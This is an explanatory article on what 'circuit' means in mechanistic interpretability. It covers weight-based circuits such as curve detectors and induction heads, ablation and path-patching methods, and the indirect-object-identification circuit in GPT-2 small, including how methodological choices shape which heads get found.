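# What "circuit" means in mechanistic interpretability, and what counts as finding one

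## The parts of a transformer and what an ablation does

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Its central object is the circuit, a part of the network that researchers say carries out some computation. Two teams can each publish "the circuit" for the same task in the same model and mean different objects. Hanna and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, compares numbers, and described a circuit made of the model's built-in components. For the same task and model, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, described a circuit made of features, which they had extracted with an auxiliary network. Researchers also test circuits differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*,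 compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

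Every layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, so that a head working at the last word of a sentence can bring in something about a name ten words back. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position (from vectors known as queries and keys) and, separately, what to copy from there (from vectors known as values). An MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, moves nothing between positions. It applies the same nonlinear function at each position in turn. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$, then

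$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_i \text{head}_{\ell,i}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The equations, like most of the literature, omit a rescaling step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, the residual stream equals the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP layer (144 heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small). The model multiplies this sum by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so every logit splits into contributions from single components. These contributions are not independent, because what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones put into the stream.

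### Features, neurons and the tools that extract features

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples such as "this text is Python code" or "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". The usual hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the vectors the network computes as it runs. If so, the feature's strength on a given input is the dot product of the activation with that direction.

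Many neurons, the single coordinates in the middle of an MLP layer, represent more than one feature. For example, one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The standard explanation, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little.

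For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the right answer. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. However, neither coordinate can be interpreted on its own, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

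Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are no more features than neurons. Whatever causes polysemantic neurons, researchers who want readable units have to look for directions that do not line up with neurons. Their main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder.

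A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the direction of that feature and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

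where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises having many features active. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is strongest.

A transcoder is built like an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so the first term of its loss becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$. While an autoencoder lists what is present at one point in the network, a transcoder approximates the layer's computation in units that a person may be able to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which tool had produced each feature. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

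Neither tool is certain to recover the network's own features. Both leave a reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues also report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. A circuit built from such features therefore depends partly on the training run that produced them.

### A small computational graph

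A computational graph is a drawing of a computation. In the version that Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use, the nodes are functions and the directed edges carry values from one function to the next. Take a transformer with a single layer, two heads A and B, and one MLP layer M. With the embedding E at the start and the output O at the end, it has five nodes and nine edges:

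| Node | Receives from | Sends to |
|---|---|---|
| E (embedding) | – | A, B, M, O |
| A (head) | E | M, O |
| B (head) | E | M, O |
| M (MLP layer) | E, A, B | O |
| O (output) | E, A, B, M | – |

The edge from A to O, written A→O, skips M. It exists because whatever A adds to the residual stream is still there at the end, so A affects the output directly as well as through M. For the same reason, every node in a deeper model has an edge to every node in a later layer. A and B share no edge because heads in the same layer work in parallel.

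The same model can be drawn as different graphs. One could merge A and B into a single attention node, which leaves six edges, or split M into its neurons or into transcoder features, which gives thousands. The choice of graph determines what a circuit can consist of before anyone runs an experiment.

A path is a chain of edges from start to end, such as E→A→M→O. The small graph has six paths. Each additional layer of the same kind multiplies that number by six, so twelve layers have about 2.2 billion paths. Researchers therefore seldom test all paths and mostly work with nodes or edges.

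### The IOI task and the logit difference

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced GPT-2 small's behaviour on them to a set of attention heads.

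The main measure of success was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49 percent, because the model also assigns probability to words that are not names, which the logit difference ignores. A component that raises both names' logits equally, for example by detecting that a name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged.

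Because logits are sums, logit differences are sums as well. Suppose that on one prompt the small model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5, and that the difference of 3.5 is made up of 2.0 from A, 0.5 from B, 1.0 from M and nothing from the embedding. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below.) "Mary" is then about 33 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, partly because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. A weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise.

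### Replacing an activation

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model until the component has produced its output, puts some other value in its place and lets the run continue. If the behaviour suffers, the component mattered. For head A the outcomes might look like this:

| What the researcher replaces | Direct effect of A | B | M | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
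| A, with zero | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| A, with its mean | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A, with its value on an altered prompt | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Edge A→O only, altered prompt | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Edge A→M only, altered prompt | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind and the hardest to interpret, because zero is not a neutral value for a component. If A adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, besides whatever it adds about names, training will have fitted M's weights to that constant. Removing the constant gives M an input unlike any in training. In the table, M then pushes towards the wrong name, which makes A look more important for the task than it is. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on GPT-2 small and found the results noisy.

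Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the result depends on which prompts are in the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved that clue. They computed a separate average for each template to keep the grammar fixed.

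Resample ablation takes the value from a run on one altered prompt. It is the most common form of activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains why resampling over many altered prompts differs from mean ablation. Resampling averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation inserts a single average value, and a nonlinear component such as M responds differently to the two. An advantage of resampling is that it inserts only values the model really produces. Other options include optimal ablation, listed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which inserts a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions.

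What a patching experiment can find depends on how the prompt is altered. If the second half of the sentence reads "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes "John", and patching finds components that carry the identity or position of the indirect object. It misses components that only detect a repeated name, since both prompts have one. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings instead of changing words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with changed words. The noise experiment alone would have suggested a much more sharply localised mechanism.

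Patching can be done in two directions. Noising, which the table uses, runs the model on the normal prompt and inserts a value from the altered one to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt, where the logit difference is about zero, and inserts A's normal value to test whether that is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results. If M contributes almost nothing unless both heads supply their normal values, noising A removes 2.8 of the 3.5, or 80 percent, while denoising A restores its own 2.0 and perhaps 0.1 from M, or 60 percent in total. If M needed only one of the two heads, noising would instead understate A's contribution, because B's normal value would be enough for M to keep contributing.

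Replacing A's output changes what both M and O receive. Path patching separates these two effects. In its simplest form, it replaces the value on one edge and leaves every other edge alone. Patching A→O causes a drop of 2.0 and patching A→M causes a drop of 0.8, so most of the head's influence in this example is direct. The two drops add up to the 2.8 for the whole head only because O is a plain sum. When two patched edges end in the same nonlinear node, their separate effects generally don't add up to the effect of patching both.

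"Path patching" has more than one meaning. Barez and colleagues define it as an intervention on single edges, which Miller and colleagues call edge patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the term for interventions on any set of complete paths from input to output. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, measured a head's "direct" effect on the output by holding all other heads at their normal values but recomputing the MLP layers, so effects that passed through an MLP layer still counted as direct. On the small graph, their procedure would give a logit difference of 0.7 for the path from A to the output, whereas patching the single edge A→O gives 1.5.

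## Circuits as features joined by weights

The field's original definition of a circuit came from research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative: features are the basic unit of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted edges between them in the original network. Later glossaries reuse this wording, which doesn't mention ablation.

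These edges are weights, which stay the same once training ends, so a researcher can look them up without running the model. The edges in the small computational graph above, such as A→O, instead carried values that changed with every prompt.

If two features are single neurons in adjacent layers, the edge between them is one entry of the weight matrix $W$. If they are directions $n_1$ and $n_2$, the glossary in *Zoom In* gives the edge as $n_1 W n_2^T$. For example, take

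$$n_1 = (1, 0), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad n_2 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights that leave one neuron of the earlier layer. The product $n_1 W$ is $(2, 0)$, and its dot product with $n_2$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 1.2$. This is the weight of the edge between the two features, and it is the same for every input. If the first feature has strength 3, it adds 3.6 to the second feature before any nonlinearity, and if its strength is 0, it adds nothing.

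### The curve-detector circuit

The main example in *Zoom In* comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some neurons in one of its early layers respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

An edge between two neurons explains little unless both neurons have a known meaning, so the researchers first had to show that these neurons detect curves. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. His labels separated cleanly by activation. Synthetic drawings of curves excited the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But clear and imperfect curves accounted for only an estimated 55 percent of the neuron's total activation, and *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors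 and noise. Barely visible changes in a drawing could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every location in an image. The edge between two of its neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The 5-by-5 grid connecting an early, simpler curve detector to a later one of the same orientation has large positive weights along a curve and small negative or zero weights around it. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a procedure in which the later neuron checks each point along the curve for a short piece of curve running in the right direction. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at the same points. If the later detector prefers a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

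Besides the weights themselves, Olah and colleagues offered two arguments based on circuits. One is that later neurons use the curve detectors as one would expect, to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The other is that a person who understands the procedure can write it by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, and its neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the procedure can produce roughly the right behaviour, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that procedure, since different weights can give similar responses.

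Olah and colleagues also proposed a more demanding test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. *Zoom In* describes a plan for such an edit to another circuit, which detects dog heads facing left or right, but reports no result.

The team acknowledged that the curve circuit has "a long tail of smaller connections to other features" and that they did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that the team generally looked at the largest weights because examining all of them was impractical. They did not know how much the small weights contributed to the computation.

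The numerical example shows why an edge's size alone isn't enough to decide whether to leave it out. If we add a second feature, $(0, 1)$, to the earlier layer, its edge to $n_2$ is $1 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = -0.2$. A researcher might well leave this edge out of a diagram because it is much smaller than the first feature's edge of 1.2. But if the second feature has strength 30 on some input and the first has strength 3, the small edge contributes −6 and the large one 3.6.

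### Circuits inside an attention head

The neurons of an image model have fixed connections to the previous layer, but an attention head's connections between positions change with the text. Elhage and colleagues adapted the weight-level approach to heads by studying small transformers without MLP layers.

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, now as a column vector. A head has four weight matrices, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. Leaving out a scaling factor and the rule that a head can't look ahead, its output at position $i$ is

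$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x).$$

The matrices appear only in pairs. $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ determines how much the head attends to each position, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from there. In a one-layer model, both can be extended to the vocabulary by multiplying in the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the matrix $W_U$ that produces the logits:

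| Name | Matrix | What one entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ | The attention score between a present token and an earlier token |
| OV circuit | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | The effect on one next-token logit if the head attends fully to an earlier token |

Reading these matrices can reveal mistakes that a model will make. For example, one head may raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of trained models.

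They then expanded the whole model into paths. Because layers add to the residual stream, a one-layer model is a product of sums, which one can multiply out. With $t_j$ as the vector that has a 1 for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere,

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

The first term is the direct path from the present token to the prediction, which can only capture facts about adjacent tokens, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head. With two layers of twelve heads each, the expansion instead has $(1 + 12)^2 = 169$ terms: the direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through a pair. The expansion is linear in the tokens only if the attention patterns $A$ are held fixed. The patterns depend on the whole text, because the softmax divides attention among all earlier tokens.

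Elhage and colleagues wrote that they understood the one-layer model about as well as one understands a giant linear regression from its coefficients. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries.

A QK circuit is a matrix inside one attention head, and it need not have anything to do with a task. Every head in GPT-2 small has one, including heads that contribute nothing to the IOI task, and so does every head in a model with random weights. Asking whether a QK circuit is faithful makes sense only once someone has named a behaviour. The curve circuit is different because researchers selected its neurons and edges and claimed that this selection explains how the network detects curves.

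### The induction circuit

The best-known result from this work is a circuit of two heads in successive layers that lets a model continue a sequence from earlier in the same text. For example, if a text contains "Durs" followed by "ley", the circuit lets the model predict "ley" when "Durs" appears again.

1. In the first layer, a head that attends to the previous token works at the position of "ley". It copies information about "Durs" into the residual stream there.
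2. In the second layer, the induction head works at the new "Durs". It forms a query from that token and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. The key at "ley" contains what the first head wrote, so it matches.
3. The induction head attends to "ley", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

The first head supplies part of the second head's key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. They measured its strength from the weights alone, as

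$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. From this they subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. The measure does the job of an edge weight between two heads.

If this explanation is right, the second head's QK circuit should also match tokens with themselves, and its OV circuit should copy them. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did in all the induction heads. The heads also attended to the right places in repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

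The authors later found a bug in the code that computed the composition strengths. The corrected diagram still showed the connection from the previous-token head. It also showed that two of the induction heads depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens, though the explanation had seemed complete without it.

This method doesn't extend easily to full transformers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because they are nonlinear, one can't simply multiply the matrices on either side. Elhage and colleagues expected progress on MLP layers to require interpretable neurons, which they had had little success finding.

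### Large weights that do nothing

In a transformer, the counterpart of Olah's edge is a virtual weight, the product of all the matrices along the path from one feature to another through the residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) computed every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer, using a transcoder to extract features from its MLP layer. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million virtual weights.

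The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse, though it does so very slightly. Its measured effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because "utions" is never a plausible continuation there and other paths lower its logit.

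Such weights arise from superposition. Suppose the network in the earlier example, where three features share a plane, only has to pass each feature on unchanged, so that $W$ is the identity matrix. The edge from each feature to itself is then 1, but the edge to each of the other two is −0.5 because the directions overlap. Six of the nine edges have no function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the weights on these six edges interference weights.

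Here the useful edges are the largest, so a size threshold would find them. Olah, Turner and Conerly also built a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where useful and interfering weights overlap in size. They had seen signs of the same overlap in a real language model. They suggested that interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than explaining its response to one prompt.

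Turner and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds by scoring each virtual weight by its effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from a training loss of about 3.3. Removing weights by size instead did far more damage. Some large weights are still informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the tokens one would expect.

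In another case, large weights cancelled out. Weaker and negative weights, combined with information from attention, drove a feature for line breaks in code. The largest positive weights into the feature came from token positions, which would suggest that it depends on a token's position in the text. But a second path, through the attention heads, carried almost exactly the opposite signal, so the sum was close to constant.

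To get these scores, the team ran the model on about 537 million tokens. The parameters alone did not show which weights mattered, even though a weight-level circuit was supposed to be readable from them. The circuit was also still large after filtering. In a random sample, almost half of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, so tens of millions of useful weights may remain in a single-layer model.

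Nonlinearities cause separate problems. To connect neurons more than one layer apart in InceptionV1, researchers multiplied the weight matrices and ignored the nonlinearity between them. Voss and colleagues show that this can fail for neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. An earlier fine-texture neuron excites these neurons in one arrangement and inhibits them in the other. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the earlier neuron appears to have no influence.

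Polysemantic neurons make even a direct connection ambiguous. Olah and colleagues note that if two neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. They found such a case in InceptionV1, where a neuron that clearly detects cars passes its signal to neurons that mostly detect dogs.

### Training models with few weights

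Voss and colleagues had already suggested that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, might be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A node in their circuits is a single neuron, attention channel, or channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight.

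One of their circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies which kind of mark it was. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four central components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them.

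A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause an error, and a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Ordinary dense models of similar ability were vulnerable too. This test is close to the one proposed in *Zoom In*, but it changes the input instead of the weights.

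Averaged over 20 simple tasks, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. But a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

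The edges in these circuits are weights, but the researchers found the circuits by searching over nodes rather than by reading weights. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target while every other node was frozen at its mean. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. The search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori set a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes solved it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

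In a circuit for the sensible task, the only attention head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, whereas the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The circuit still got the right answers by keeping only value channels that respond to names. Drori had replaced removed nodes with zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with the mean, but he later thought the mean might have given more faithful circuits. He blames the search procedure and draws no conclusion about whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile.

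Later work on these models examines weights without starting from a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, and that the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. Even a complete list of interpreted weights would therefore not show where one circuit ends and another begins. To draw that boundary, a researcher has to choose a behaviour and find which parts of the network it depends on.

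## Circuits as components found by ablation

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 is a list of attention heads. They defined a circuit as a part of the computational graph responsible for some behaviour, and noted that this is coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*, whose nodes are features. Their companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, adds two differences: they did not explain the circuit at the level of parameters, and they studied it only on one set of prompts. The IOI circuit is therefore a claim about which heads matter when GPT-2 small completes sentences from 15 templates, whereas the curve circuit is supposed to detect curves in any photograph.

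### Tracing the circuit back from the output

In the templates, the repeated name can come first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", or second, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All the names, places and objects are single tokens, so sentences from one template line up word for word. This alignment matters because the nodes in the circuit are heads at particular positions, and the same head may do one thing at the second "John" and another at the final "to".

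The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the output. Their altered prompts were sentences with three different names, which have no right answer. They patched the path from each head to one chosen target, such as the logits. If the average logit difference fell sharply, the target depended on that head's output. They then used the heads they found as the next targets.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference. At the final word, these heads put an average of 59 percent of their attention on "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To check that the heads copy names in general, they multiplied the representations of many names by each head's OV matrix and converted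 the results to logits. The name itself was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They also attend to names but lower the logits of the names they attend to. The researchers called them negative name movers.

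Wang and colleagues next investigated why name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's attention depends on its queries and keys. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before any name has been repeated, so its key probably holds little information about the task. The team therefore patched the paths into the name movers' queries at the final word and found four heads that mattered: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Without the normal signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The team named the four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject, John.

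S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so that position must already contain the information that the name is a repeat. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and two attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads, with less distinct attention patterns. Patching the induction heads' keys then revealed two previous-token heads.

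With the backup heads described below, this makes 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Position where they work | Main effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | Record there that the previous word was "John", which the induction heads' keys use |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Tell the S-inhibition heads that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before |
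| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Send the same information, found through the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Change the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
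| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Final "to" | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was different, its position was different, or both. Let $p$ be 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. Let $t$ be 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it names Mary. The average logit difference was then roughly

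$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

When both signals were inverted, the formula gave −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal had more than twice as much effect as the name signal.

### Heads that matter only when others are missing

Every class had several heads, so the team checked whether they had missed any that did the same job. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated path patching with those heads knocked out and found that other heads had taken over the copying. They kept eight of these that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 percent. They called that cutoff arbitrary, and the total of 26 heads in the circuit depends on it.

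In the undamaged model, four of the eight heads behave like weaker name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John". The label "backup" therefore refers to what the heads do after an ablation, not to a shared mechanism.

In an invented example, a model's logit difference is 3.5. It falls to 3.4 when a backup head is removed, 3.3 when the name movers are removed, and 1.8 when all of them are removed. Removing the backup head therefore lowers the logit difference by only 0.1 in the intact model, but by 1.5 once the name movers are gone. A search that removes one head at a time would discard the backup head. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) rank heads by this growth in effect, although they measure the effect on the whole output distribution. Given the three name movers, their method ranked a documented backup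 head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

When they measured the compensation again, removing the name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) likewise reports that the backup heads look unimportant while the name movers are working.

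Part of the reason is how the heads are connected. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found from the weights that when a name mover copies a name, backup heads attend to that name less and negative heads attend to it more. Without the name movers, the backup heads therefore copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less. The negative heads account for 39 percent of the compensation, though they are not backup heads. Some compensation involves no other head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that removing a head changes the scale factor in the final layer normalisation, which can enlarge the contributions of all the remaining components.

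Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads develop because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout can't fully explain self-repair, since McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppressing heads in models trained without it.

### Choices that shaped the result

The list of heads depends on how the researchers set up the experiments. The logit difference compares only two names, and averaging it over prompts hides variation. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports results for all nine million prompts that fit the templates with the repeated name first. The model gave the wrong name a higher logit on 1.35 percent of them. The failures were concentrated on certain names. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the average logit difference was only 0.02.

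Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted a prompt as a success only if the model's next word was the right name. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 prompts with other objects. The model can fail this test even when the logit difference is large and positive, so a circuit for the logit difference explains how the model ranks Mary against John, but not whether its next word is a name.

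Averaging over prompts can also merge different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by which name comes first. The companion post had already reported that the logit difference varied between prompts by about 40 percent of its average. The researchers could not explain this variation and thought they had probably found only the circuit that was most active across the set.

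The team nearly missed two of the seven classes of heads because of the reference prompts it used for mean ablation. In an early version of the work, it averaged activations over IOI sentences. This preserved the information that a name was repeated, so removing the induction and duplicate-token heads seemed to do little. These heads appeared to matter only after the team switched to sentences with three different names.

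The direction of patching also affects the results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small once by noising and once by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompts only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when they used three unrelated names, as in the original study. Denoising gave duplicate-token and previous-token heads scores near zero, because restoring one of them has no effect unless the heads that use its output are also working normally. Wang and colleagues might have left out both classes if they had relied on denoising single heads.

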